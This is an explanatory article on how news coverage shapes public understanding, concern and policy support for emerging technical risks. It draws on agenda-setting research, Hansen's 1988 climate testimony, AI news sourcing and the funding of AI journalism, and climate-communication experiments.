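# How media coverage builds public support for action on emerging technical risks

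## What the claim is and how it can be tested

Research on media effects is the study of how news and other mass communication change what people know, worry about and want governments to do. Part of it concerns emerging technical risks, which are possible harms from a technology or physical process that most people cannot observe directly and that have not yet happened at full scale. Climate change was such a risk in the 1980s, and advanced artificial intelligence is one now. Journalists and scientists often expect reporting on such a risk to build public understanding, then worry, then support for action before the harm occurs.

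### The claim and its denial

Shakeel Hashim made the claim in *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025 published by Nieman Lab, a website about the future of journalism. He begins with the NASA scientist James Hansen telling the US Senate in 1988 that human activity was changing the climate. Hashim says that for decades afterwards, journalists presented both sides despite a scientific consensus (a practice researchers call false balance) and said too little about remedies. He concludes that this failure "has undoubtedly led the public and policymakers" to take the problem less seriously than they should have. He fears the same will happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks.

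Hashim offers no evidence for the causal step. Archives record how reporters covered Hansen's warning, but in writing "undoubtedly" he assumes that the public and governments would have responded if better reporting had begun in 1988. He also has a professional stake in the answer, as grants director at Tarbell, which funds AI reporting. He wrote before the heavy AI coverage of 2026, which researchers can now examine as a case.

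*The climate crisis is a story for every beat* (2019), by the journalist Rosalind Donald in the Columbia Journalism Review, comes close to denying the claim. Donald writes that coverage by climate journalists "has never spurred a comprehensive social response". She opens with the reporter Brian Kahn, who followed coverage of the UN climate conference in Copenhagen ten years earlier and expected climate change to become a topic in political debate, bars and school meetings. It did not, and Donald found that silence was still normal even among people who said they accepted climate change.

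The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Donald also describes the coverage as thin and episodic. She cites a count by the monitoring group Media Matters for America in which climate coverage on ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox fell by 45 percent between 2017 and 2018. The lack of response could mean that coverage does not move people, or that there was too little of it to tell. Deciding between these explanations requires stating more exactly what coverage is supposed to do.

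### The links in the chain

*The Journalism of Outrage*, a book on investigative reporting by seven authors associated with Northwestern University, examines this expectation, which it calls the "Mobilization Model". According to a review published by Sources, the model is that reporting must change public opinion before it can lead to reform. The book's surveys of the public before and after six investigative projects gave inconsistent results.

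One reason for inconsistency is that the model combines several steps into one. There are at least seven steps for an emerging technical risk, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | What would show that it held |
|---|---|
| The risk becomes news | Counts of stories, their length and their prominence |
| People see the news | Audience figures and questions about what people read or watched |
| They understand it | Correct answers to factual questions |
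| They worry | Answers about how worried they are |
| The risk rises in their priorities | The share who name it among the country's most important problems |
| They support a measure | Agreement with a stated policy |
| Governments act | Laws, budgets and enforcement |

People may understand a news report about a problem without becoming more likely to want action on it. In the spring of 2007, the trustees of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, issued a formal warning about its finances. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, studied public opinion before and after that warning and a later government announcement. They found that many people could recall facts from the news without changing their beliefs and opinions.

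These losses compound. If half of the public dropped out at each of the five links between seeing the news and supporting a measure, about 3 percent would reach the end. This figure is only an illustration, and real losses would be less regular, because people who follow the news closely probably pass several links together. The order of the links can also vary. Someone may support a regulation because a trusted politician does, while understanding little about the risk.

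Media coverage can also lead governments to act without first changing public opinion. *Media and agenda setting* (Cook, Tyler and colleagues, 1983) describes an experiment built around a single media event, which changed how important the general public and government policymakers thought the issue was. Policy also changed, but the researchers attributed this to collaboration between journalists and government staff, not to the shift in public opinion. A new law that follows a wave of coverage is therefore weak evidence that the coverage worked through the public.

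### Five terms that are easy to confuse

Agenda setting refers to the effect of the amount of media coverage on which issues people think are important. Definitions differ on whether the link is causal. *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) describes a strong correlation between the emphasis the media place on issues and the importance audiences attach to them. *Agenda-Setting, Priming, and Framing* (Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke) says that agenda setting occurs when more coverage leads people to see an issue as more important. Only this second, causal definition supports the chain from media coverage to public support for action.

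Framing refers to the choice of which aspects of an issue a report stresses, and to the effect of that choice on people's judgement. In Robert Entman's definition, which Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces, a frame promotes a particular account of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what should follow. Two reports might give the same facts about a new AI system, but one could present it as a threat to jobs and the other as part of a contest with China. Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish agenda setting, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it. They suggest that mere exposure may be enough for agenda setting, whereas framing probably requires the audience to pay attention. They also warn that some researchers use "framing" so loosely that it covers almost any persuasive message.

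Salience, concern and policy support describe the audience. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person thinks about or votes on. Pollsters commonly measure it with Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a risk, and policy support is whether they say they agree with a specific government measure when asked about it.

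Worry about a risk, support for regulating it and the priority people give it can move separately. A person may be very worried about AI, agree that governments should license the largest systems, and still name the cost of living as the country's main problem and vote on that. When each respondent names a single top problem, one issue can gain only if another loses, whereas worry can rise about everything at once. A poll showing that most people favour a rule does not show whether any of them would notice if the legislature dropped it.

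### Where agenda setting comes from

From the 1940s onwards, American studies of propaganda and election campaigns had found that the mass media mostly reinforced people's existing preferences and seldom changed them. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw looked for a different kind of influence, taking their hypothesis from Bernard Cohen's work on the press and foreign policy. Cohen had written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

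The study took place in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. Between 18 September and 6 October, interviewers spoke to 100 registered voters who had not definitely decided how to vote. Each voter named the two or three main things they thought the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. McCombs and Shaw also collected campaign coverage from the nine outlets that supplied almost all the community's political news: five newspapers, two news magazines and the evening broadcasts of NBC and CBS. They sorted the answers and the coverage into 15 categories and separated major items from minor ones by length and position. A television story, for instance, counted as major if it lasted at least 45 seconds or was one of the first three in the broadcast.

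The voters' priorities matched the news almost exactly. The correlation between voters' emphasis on the main issues and the emphasis in major news items was +.967, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For minor items it was +.979. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters who leaned towards a candidate were just picking up the news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities matched the news as a whole more closely than the news about their own party or candidate.

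The figures are striking, but they compare one group of voters with one body of coverage at a single time, over few issues. The paper's breakdown of issue coverage lists five: foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. McCombs and Shaw said that the correlations did not prove an agenda-setting effect. Voters and editors might have been reacting to the same events, or editors might have been giving audiences what they already cared about. McCombs and Shaw answered both explanations with reasonable arguments, but not with measurements. They thought the first unlikely because hardly anyone could observe a national campaign except through the media, and the second unlikely because journalists and their audiences usually disagree about what is newsworthy.

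In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counted more than 300 later studies and reported that the vast majority of comparisons gave correlations of +.50 or higher. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, were less satisfied with the early work. They argued that data from a single point in time cannot test a claim about change, and that the phrase "stunningly successful" overstated the evidence.

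Researchers tested for cause directly in an experiment with residents of the New Haven area. On four consecutive days, the residents came to a converted office to watch what they believed was the previous evening's network news. The researchers had inserted real stories from an archive into some of the broadcasts. Among 13 viewers who saw stories about weaknesses in US defences, defence rose from sixth to second in a ranking of eight national problems, while its rank stayed stable in a control group of 15. In a second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second among 14 viewers who saw stories about it. The groups were small, but because viewers were assigned to them at random, it is much safer to infer that coverage caused the change than it was in Chapel Hill.

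The measure of importance added together four answers: how important the viewer thought the problem was, whether the government should do more about it even at the cost of higher taxes, how much the viewer cared about it, and how much the viewer talked about it. It therefore mixes salience with concern and a form of policy support. The answers tended to go together, which partly justifies adding them, but we can't tell from the total which of them the news changed. This limits what we can conclude about the chain from this result.

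### What each kind of study can show

In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Because the groups are random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text. The main weakness is that everyone in the treatment group receives the message, usually without competing messages or distractions, whereas in ordinary life most people miss most news.

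Barabas and Jerit compared the effects of information given in surveys with the effects of real news. In March 2007, two polling firms gave some respondents a short passage stating that Medicare's trust fund would run out in 2018, and gave others no such information. The firms surveyed the public again after the trustees issued their real warning on 23 April. A second study repeated the comparison in 2008 with the launch of a new US citizenship test. The survey passages raised knowledge and changed attitudes, but the real announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. Effects appeared only among people likely to have come across the same facts in the media, and even these were smaller than in the surveys and sometimes in the opposite direction. A survey experiment on climate or AI news is therefore best read as an estimate of how a message can affect someone who has taken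 it in.

Field experiments bring random assignment into everyday life. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, describe a trade-off between the control of the laboratory and the realism of the field. The most ambitious field experiment with news outlets is by King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, who recruited 48 mostly small American outlets. Groups of two to five outlets prepared articles on a shared subject within one of 11 policy areas, including climate. King and his colleagues then randomly chose which of two similar weeks the articles would appear in. Over the week of publication, social media discussion of the policy area grew by a total of about 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 additional posts.

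The design gives good grounds for saying that the articles caused the posts. But a post may express alarm, approval or contempt, and people who post are not the whole public. The main weakness of field experiments is that they take a lot of time and effort to cover very little. The researchers needed nearly five years of negotiation with editors, and each pair of weeks yielded one observation. They also had to exclude breaking news, because it can't be held for a randomly chosen date. That leaves out accidents and sudden disclosures, which are often how a technical risk becomes major news.

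Time-series studies track coverage, opinion and other factors over months or years and estimate how they move together. They examine real news and real publics, and they can show which moved first and how long a change lasted. Their main weakness is in establishing whether coverage caused the change in opinion. A heatwave or a laboratory accident can raise coverage and worry at the same time, and editors also respond to what their audiences already care about. Statistical controls can account only for influences that researchers have measured.

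Short series can also produce strong correlations by chance. Winter, Eyal and Rogers, in *Issue-Specific Agenda-Setting*, compared four Canadian Gallup polls from 1977 and 1978 with the front pages of the Toronto Star in the six months before each. For national unity, the correlation with coverage four months earlier was .978, but this apparently strong delayed effect rests on four data points, as the researchers acknowledged. Longer series reduce this problem, but they don't account for events that influence both the news and opinion.

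### Why technical risks depend on the news

People learn about rising prices when they buy groceries, but they have no comparable way to learn the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or how an AI system behaved in a safety test. In 1922, the American writer Walter Lippmann described public affairs as "out of reach, out of sight, out of mind" for most citizens. That description fits emerging technical risks better than it fits most political issues.

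Researchers call an issue obtrusive when people experience it directly. Zucker (1978), in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, proposed that the news influences opinion most on unobtrusive issues and on those that have only recently begun to receive heavy coverage. On this account, personal experience filters the coverage and partly overrides it. According to Winter and colleagues, Zucker found agenda-setting effects for pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not for the cost of living, unemployment or crime.

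The New Haven experiments fit the pattern. One group watched eight stories about inflation, totaling 21 minutes. This was more than the pollution group saw about pollution, but inflation did not become more important to the viewers. Iyengar and colleagues attributed this to the viewers' initial ratings of inflation, which averaged 18.5 out of a possible 20 and so had almost no room to rise. This explanation may be the same as Zucker's, since viewers probably rated inflation so highly because they were paying the higher prices themselves. The groups had only about 15 viewers each, too few to tell the two explanations apart.

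People can depend on the news for information without being influenced by it. McCombs argues that the media set the agenda only when people find the news relevant. The strength of the effect then depends on what he calls need for orientation, which is low when a topic seems irrelevant, moderate when people find it relevant but feel they already understand it, and high when they find it relevant and are uncertain about it. The correlation between television's issue agenda and people's own was +.05 among those with a low need for orientation, +.41 among those with a moderate need and +.55 among those with a high need. A risk that is technical, distant and unfamiliar can easily seem irrelevant. If Zucker is also right that the news loses influence the longer an issue has been prominent, coverage of an emerging risk has the most influence early on, when many people do not yet see why the risk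 concerns them.

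## How a technical risk becomes news and whose claims the news carries

News organisations mostly report events, and a risk that builds slowly or has not yet caused harm rarely produces one. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere every day, so no single day gives an editor a reason to run the story. Such a risk usually enters the news when someone ties it to a specific event, such as a hearing, a report or an accident. Reporters then need an authoritative source who will state the risk plainly. An editor is more likely to accept the story if it involves a conflict, and it also helps if the outlet employs a specialist who can tell whether the claim is new. James Hansen's Senate testimony of 23 June 1988 had all of these advantages.

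### Hansen's testimony as a news event

Hansen had already testified to Senate committees about warming in June 1986 and November 1987, and the press had almost ignored him. Besel (2013), in *Accommodating Climate Change Science*, searched a news database for stories that mentioned him and found one article in the Washington Post on the 1986 testimony, none there on the 1987 testimony, and nothing in the New York Times on either. In 1988 the New York Times put him on its front page, and newspapers as far away as London reported his remarks.

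Besel attributes much of the difference to how Hansen spoke. In 1986 he opened with the capabilities and limits of climate models, and the chairman, Senator John Chafee, had to ask him to slow down. In 1987 he still dwelt on methods and called part of his forecast a guess. A senior Commerce Department official told the same hearings that no one had confirmed any direct climate change from carbon dioxide. In 1988 Hansen began with his conclusions. He said that the Earth was warmer than at any time in the instrumental record, that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with a high degree of confidence, and that the effect was already large enough to start changing the odds of summer heat waves. Senator Timothy Wirth, who ran the hearing, moved him to the front of the witness list in case the television cameras left early.

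The weather had also changed, and three hearings are too few to separate its effect from the speech's. The Midwest was in severe drought. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Greenhouse Effect': Stratosphere Becoming a Hot Topic* (1988), the temperature in Washington reached 98°F (37°C) on the day of the hearing. Its reporters thought the drought gave people an idea of the misery warming could bring, and that the recent loss of ozone over Antarctica had already shown the public that humans could damage the atmosphere.

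Hansen also prepared for the press. In his account *1988*, Hansen (2021) recalls telephoning the environmental advocate Rafe Pomerance the day before the hearing to ensure good coverage. He wrote a line for reporters, "it is time to stop waffling so much", but forgot to use it during the hearing. Afterwards Philip Shabecoff of the New York Times asked him what rise in temperature would confirm that humans were the cause, a question that takes some knowledge of the subject. Hansen answered that there was no magic number and delivered his line, which Shabecoff quoted prominently the next day.

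The conflict in the story was between Hansen and more cautious scientists. Near the start of *Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells US Senate*, Shabecoff (1988) wrote that scientists had until then hesitated to attribute recent warming to pollution. On the morning of the hearing, a senior NASA colleague said in front of Hansen that no respectable scientist would claim to have detected human-made warming. After the hearing, the weather forecaster Jerome Namias attacked Hansen's testimony at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences.

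The drought that made the testimony newsworthy also led many reporters to get it wrong. The witnesses agreed that no one could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect, but Hansen recalls that most stories, including the television news, said he had done so. He considered Shabecoff's accurate report an exception. AP (1988) also avoided the error, opening its report by telling readers that global warming had arrived but that nobody could blame the current drought on it.

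According to a popular story, Wirth's staff left the windows open to make the hearing room hotter. Hansen and David Harwood, then Wirth's main climate aide, denied this to the Washington Post, as quoted by the conservative website Hot Air (*WaPo*, 2015). Accounts also differ on why the date was chosen. The Post concluded that a bill's timetable had determined it. The Parrot and the Igloo's *Notes* quote a book from a year after the hearing, in which the climatologist Stephen Schneider said Wirth had picked the anniversary of Washington's hottest day. According to Besel, Hansen had argued for a summer hearing after the one in November 1987, which took place on a rainy day. Even so, he and Wirth could not have planned a drought.

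Once the story was established, journalists began to pursue it themselves. Newsweek made the greenhouse effect its cover story 18 days after the testimony, and the science magazine Discover ran Revkin's *Endless Summer* (republished in 2008) as a special report. Lani Sinclair, who handled the press for the World Resources Institute, a policy research organisation, told the Los Angeles Times that in 1985 most reporters had turned down the institute's study of tropical forests, saying the United States had none. By 1988, she said, reporters were working on such issues independently and calling her for help.

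### Whether attention follows a cycle

The Los Angeles Times reporters asked whether interest would fade when the temperature dropped. Anthony Downs, an American political economist, had described a pattern of this kind sixteen years earlier. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that a domestic problem in the United States typically "leaps into prominence", stays there for a short time and then fades from public attention while still largely unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

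1. **Pre-problem:** experts and advocates recognise the problem, but most people do not.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm:** a crisis brings the problem to the attention of the mass public.
3. **Realising the cost of significant progress:** people see what a solution would require, and support softens.
4. **Gradual decline:** intense public interest fades.
5. **Post-problem:** the issue enters what Cahn, quoting Downs, calls "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

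The events of 1988 fit the early stages well. The first scientific paper on the greenhouse effect had appeared in 1896, but for most of the following century mainly scientists discussed the subject. In the summer of 1988, two sweeping bills reached the Senate, and Wirth's quickly attracted 20 co-sponsors. The drawbacks of acting came up almost at once, when a spokesman for the American Petroleum Institute warned that some of the remedies would mean substantial changes to the American way of life. Public attention can also have effects that outlast it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a study of US federal organisations, found that their activity peaked during the height of public concern or immediately afterwards.

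The later history fits this pattern less well. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder counts newspaper articles around the world that mention climate change or global warming. Its count peaked in 2021, 33 years after Hansen's testimony. *Media Shied Away From Climate Coverage in 2025 Despite Increased Reader Interest* (2026) reports MeCCO's finding that coverage in 2025 was 14 percent below 2024 and 38 percent below the peak, but still the tenth highest in 22 years of counting. The fall continued into 2026. MeCCO's *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026) put March coverage 38 percent below the previous March, and MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026) put coverage in the first half of the year just under 32 percent below the first half of 2025. By June the gap had narrowed to 13 percent.

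Downs allowed for revivals of interest, so a late peak does not refute his theory. But because he set no limit on their size or timing, the theory would fit almost any series that rises and falls, and its fit with climate coverage is weak evidence for it. MeCCO also counts what journalists publish, whereas Downs described public attention. The two seem to have diverged in 2025, when coverage fell although readers' interest was growing, so boredom among readers does not explain that decline.

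Other counts also show the fall. According to Radio Free's *Climate Coverage Plunges Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026), the share of US online news articles containing the phrase "climate change" reached 3.4 percent in October 2021, just before the UN climate conference in Glasgow. It averaged 2.4 percent in 2021, 1.3 percent in 2025 and 1.1 percent in the first three months of 2026. Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House, A Quiet Media, A Silenced Majority* (2026) reports that ABC, CBS and NBC cut the airtime they gave to climate change by 35 percent in 2025.

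The timing of the decline in climate coverage suggests that competing news and politics played a part. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports that climate coverage made up a monthly average of 2.2 percent of US articles from January 2021 to November 2024, when Donald Trump won his second term, and 1.2 percent from then until March 2026. Grist points to the daily upheavals of his administration and the war on Iran, and traces the start of the shift to the COVID-19 pandemic. US politics can't be the whole explanation, because coverage also fell in Germany, where Climate Matters' *German media* (2026) found that climate articles dropped from 2.3 percent of leading outlets' output in 2019 to 0.9 percent in early 2026.

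Some of the measured decline may reflect a change in vocabulary. James Painter of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, interviewed in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, agrees that British coverage has dropped but warns that many stories there now concern the contested target of net zero emissions by 2050, and that some of these never use the phrases MeCCO searches for. A keyword count can therefore miss political coverage that may matter more to policy than a report on a new scientific study.

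Counts also depend on which outlets researchers include. Brookings' *The growing divide in media coverage of climate change* compared five national newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, with the other US outlets in a large news database. Since 2012, coverage had risen by 300 percent in the five papers and at about half that rate in the other outlets. The chance that the other outlets would cover climate change more than the five papers did on any given day fell from 30 percent in 2011 to about 3 percent by 2022.

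The national papers published only 0.6 percent of the articles in the 2022 data, yet many earlier studies of climate coverage relied on papers like these because they are easy to search. Such studies probably overstate how much climate news most Americans saw. The Brookings comparison is also limited, because the database grew tenfold over the period and the researchers could not separate local stories from reprinted agency reports. But reprints also reach local readers, so they arguably belong in a count of what people saw.

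### Who supplies the content of AI news

An AI company can provide most of what a news story needs by itself. The release of a new model is an event with a specific date, and the company's executives and researchers are the obvious people to quote. Reporters also depend on the developer's account of what the system can do, because outsiders often cannot examine it before its release. Hansen's temperature record, by contrast, could be checked by other scientists against their own measurements.

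Researchers had noticed this dependence by 2018, when Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen published *An Industry-Led Debate*, a Reuters Institute factsheet on British coverage of AI. They found that nearly 60 percent of the articles centred on industry products, announcements or other initiatives. Right-leaning outlets gave more attention to economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. These findings describe coverage before ChatGPT, when AI was a much smaller subject.

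Felix Simon, who studies AI and journalism, makes a similar criticism of more recent reporting. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, he says that journalists tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, concentrate on big model releases, and underestimate the effects the technology already has. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, adds that newsrooms rarely return to ask whether a product worked or anyone adopted it, because they have moved on to the next release. Simon had earlier described a hype cycle in which coverage starts with wild expectations, splits into utopian and dystopian stories, and becomes more nuanced only after some months, just before interest cools. If he is right, the most careful reporting appears when fewer people are paying attention. Simon and Porto are giving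 their professional judgement, and neither counts how often reporters checked a claim.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured which risks the news reports. They collected English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Of the 31,252 articles whose text they could download, 12,385, or about 40 percent, described at least one negative impact of AI. They used the language model GPT-4o to summarise these impacts and sort them into the seven risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of published lists of AI risks. They tested the sorting on 300 impacts they had labelled by hand, and the model scored 0.90, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

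The harms that articles emphasized varied by country. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles about negative impacts, 37.3 percent of the American ones and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. In Britain, the most common category was deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, at 38.0 percent. System failures and dangerous capabilities, the category closest to the risks that AI safety researchers study, was most common in the United States and Israel, but even there it appeared in only about a fifth of articles.

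The 7,893 American articles also differed by the outlet's political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. One article can report several risks, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

| Risk reported | Left-rated outlets | Right-rated outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
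| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-rated and left-rated outlets could give a risk similar shares of coverage but make opposite complaints about it. Right-rated outlets warned that governments would misuse AI to suppress conservative views, while left-rated outlets warned that AI would spread far-right views. On system safety, right-rated outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-rated outlets wrote about weak safeguards in existing products. The researchers give examples of these contrasts but do not count how often they occur. The contrasts still matter for policy support because two groups of readers could become equally worried about AI but want incompatible rules.

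Paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from downloading more than four-fifths of the articles they had found, so their results mainly describe news that is free to read. Only about 460 of the American articles came from outlets rated as right-leaning. The researchers recorded which risks appeared in each article but not who had made the claims, so we cannot tell from their study whether industry still leads the coverage as it did in 2018.

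### Who pays the reporters

Checking a company's claims takes time that many newsrooms don't have, and philanthropic foundations now pay for some of it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, where Hashim worked when he made his prediction about AGI coverage, trains journalists and pays them while they work at established outlets. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* offers most fellows $60,000 to $80,000 for a 12-month programme that includes a nine-month newsroom placement. Earlier hosts include TIME, Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News. In *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an appeal for donations on Manifund, the centre argues that newsrooms lack the money for long investigations and that even a good technology desk will tend to put model releases and funding deals first. Porto, who is not raising money for a remedy, makes much the same complaint.

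The funding became a public dispute in late 2025. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News had reported that OpenAI was issuing legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). One of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, warns about AI risks and appeared in the story. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

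In September 2026 the conservative website Townhall (2026) made a similar charge about TIME's cover story "The AI Tipping Point". It claimed that two of the story's three writers, Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo, had ties to Tarbell and that TIME had reportedly not told its readers. Townhall also reproduced a social media post alleging that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz controls Tarbell and that Tarbell gives journalists large grants to place alarming AI stories in prominent outlets. The article included no reply from TIME or Tarbell.

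TIME is clearly connected with Tarbell, which lists the magazine as a host, and Tani counted four fellows there over several years. The claim of control is much weaker. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists 11 funders, including Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving. The list gives no amounts, so it does not show how far Tarbell depends on him, and several of the other funders also support work on AI risk. Tarbell Center's *Fund AI Journalism That Holds Power Accountable* gives a range of $1,000 to $15,000 for the grants, which is not especially large, though the fellowships involve much more money.

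Tarbell denies that it places stories. Its director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre keeps a strict firewall between funders and fellows and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media also said that the fellows answer to the host's editors. Naina Bajekal, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving and former executive editor of TIME, said that the foundation is not involved in coverage decisions.

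A funder can influence the news without editing it, by deciding which subjects get a reporter and who the reporter is. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell says it selects fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not for ideology. But an earlier call for applicants sought people concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI, and Tarbell's fundraising appeal is based on the belief that newsrooms will otherwise cover AI without enough urgency. If agenda-setting research is right, paying for more stories on a subject is a way to influence what the public thinks is important. Tani, whose own outlet briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow, credits the fellows with scoops, but he thinks editors should hesitate to accept reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view while trust in the media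 is so low.

Climate reporting has relied on similar funding. In 2022 the Associated Press announced more than $8 million in philanthropic grants over three years to expand its climate team. Its climate stories carry a note stating that private foundations support the coverage and that AP alone is responsible for the content. Such a note gives readers the information they need to judge the story, though it does not remove a funder's influence over which subjects get covered. TIME could have addressed the main part of Townhall's complaint with a one-sentence disclosure.

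### Whether AI companies' warnings are publicity

When an AI company warns that its technology is dangerous, it also tells investors and customers that the technology is powerful. Some critics suspect that the warnings are marketing. Others see them as an attempt to shape the law. Townhall asks whether the companies pushing hardest for regulation would gain from rules that amount to a government-built monopoly.

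Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, writes from the opposite political side and directs much of his anger at journalists. He argues that in September 2026 the press repeated unproven predictions of human extinction after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over them. He says that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman then used the fear to call for slower development, and that the panic drew attention away from corporate power and failing regulators. Bode treats the warnings as claims that software is about to become conscious, which makes them easier to dismiss. Townhall, which is just as suspicious of Coxon, describes his warning as one about AI becoming uncontrollable, which could happen without AI being conscious.

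The suspicion that warnings are marketing is somewhat plausible when a chief executive gives the warning, but less so when an employee resigns to give it. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's treatment of the press. Tani describes the company and its allies as trying to make media coverage of their industry less bleak, which a firm that welcomed frightening stories as advertising would have little reason to do. OpenAI might still want warnings that present it as the responsible party, and object only to those it does not control.

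Even a self-interested warning can be true. Hansen prepared a line for reporters and wanted his hearing held in summer, but neither fact affects the temperature record. Townhall concedes that the money behind AI safety does not show the concerns are unfounded, and Bode accepts that the fear of automated cyberattacks is largely genuine. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, told Straight Arrow that reporters have to question executives who predict that their products will put most people out of work. The same applies to predictions of catastrophe. A company's warnings and boasts often rest on the same unpublished tests, so a reporter who hasn't seen the evidence has only the company's word for either.

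## What readers learn from coverage and how long it lasts

Journalists who expect reporting to build support for action often rely on the information deficit model, which assumes that people fail to support action because they lack facts and will support it once they have them. The model appeals to journalists and scientists partly because it gives them a task they already know how to do. It also fits some of the evidence. Taube (2023) cites research in which education was the strongest single predictor of whether people were aware of climate change.

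That finding supports the model only weakly, because it concerns awareness rather than support for action, and because educated people differ from others in more than the facts they know. Taube also describes a rival account, motivated cognition, in which people accept facts that fit their attitudes and discount facts that don't. If this account is right, an article about warming could strengthen the views of readers who already worry about it and have no effect on other readers.

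Readers may learn a fact from the news, such as that human activity is warming the planet. They may also come to understand how certain gases cause the warming, or change their view of what the government should do. Researchers have measured all three, and information has changed some of them far more than others.

### How long the effect of an article lasts

In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) tested what happens when people read about climate change more than once. They surveyed the same Americans in four rounds, and 2,898 took part in the last. According to MPR News' *Factual climate change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022), participants first read an accurate science article, then said whether climate change was real and whether the government should act on it. In the second and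 third rounds, the researchers gave some people another science article and others either an opinion piece sceptical of climate science or a report on the partisan argument over it.

Reading science coverage of climate change immediately made people's beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action. Nyhan and colleagues found these gains even among Republicans and people who rejected human-caused warming, who might be expected to resist because of motivated cognition. But both gains faded. Sceptical opinion pieces also reduced them, whereas reports on partisan conflict did not. In George Washington University's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* (2022), Porter says articles casting doubt on the science "all but eliminated" the benefit.

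The deficit model is therefore partly right, since facts did change people's minds, including those of many opponents. But the effect faded, so the model is wrong that journalists need to supply the facts only once. The fading also bears on the disagreement between Hashim and Donald over climate coverage, because thin and occasional coverage would have little lasting effect even if every article worked on the day people read it.

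*Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports a separate experiment on the effect of reading a single article. Researchers randomly assigned 1,000 climate sceptics to read one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or one of two control articles, and kept 935 responses for the analysis. Reading a climate article strengthened belief in the urgency of the problem by 0.23 standard deviations. That would move a typical sceptic from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile, a noticeable but limited change.

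Repetition may help readers remember facts, but it also makes false claims more believable. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with people who accepted climate science. They were more likely to believe claims that matched their views, but seeing any claim again made it seem truer, by a similar amount for accurate and sceptical claims. An outlet that repeats a sceptical claim to discuss it may therefore make it more believable, even to readers who disagree with it.

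Reminders might also slow the fading. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, researchers gave people a message to prepare them for a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused warming. Participants saw the petition immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. The researchers expected the protection to last 10 days but not 30, so they repeated the message to some participants on the tenth day. They concluded that boosters aimed at memory make resistance last longer. Unlike an experimenter, a newspaper can't make sure that the same person gets the reminder, and the decline in climate coverage since 2021 has given readers fewer reminders of any kind.

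### Teaching the mechanism

Ranney and Clark (2016) argue in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* that the kind of information matters. They say the public hears a great deal about the effects of warming but almost never gets a clear explanation of how warming happens.

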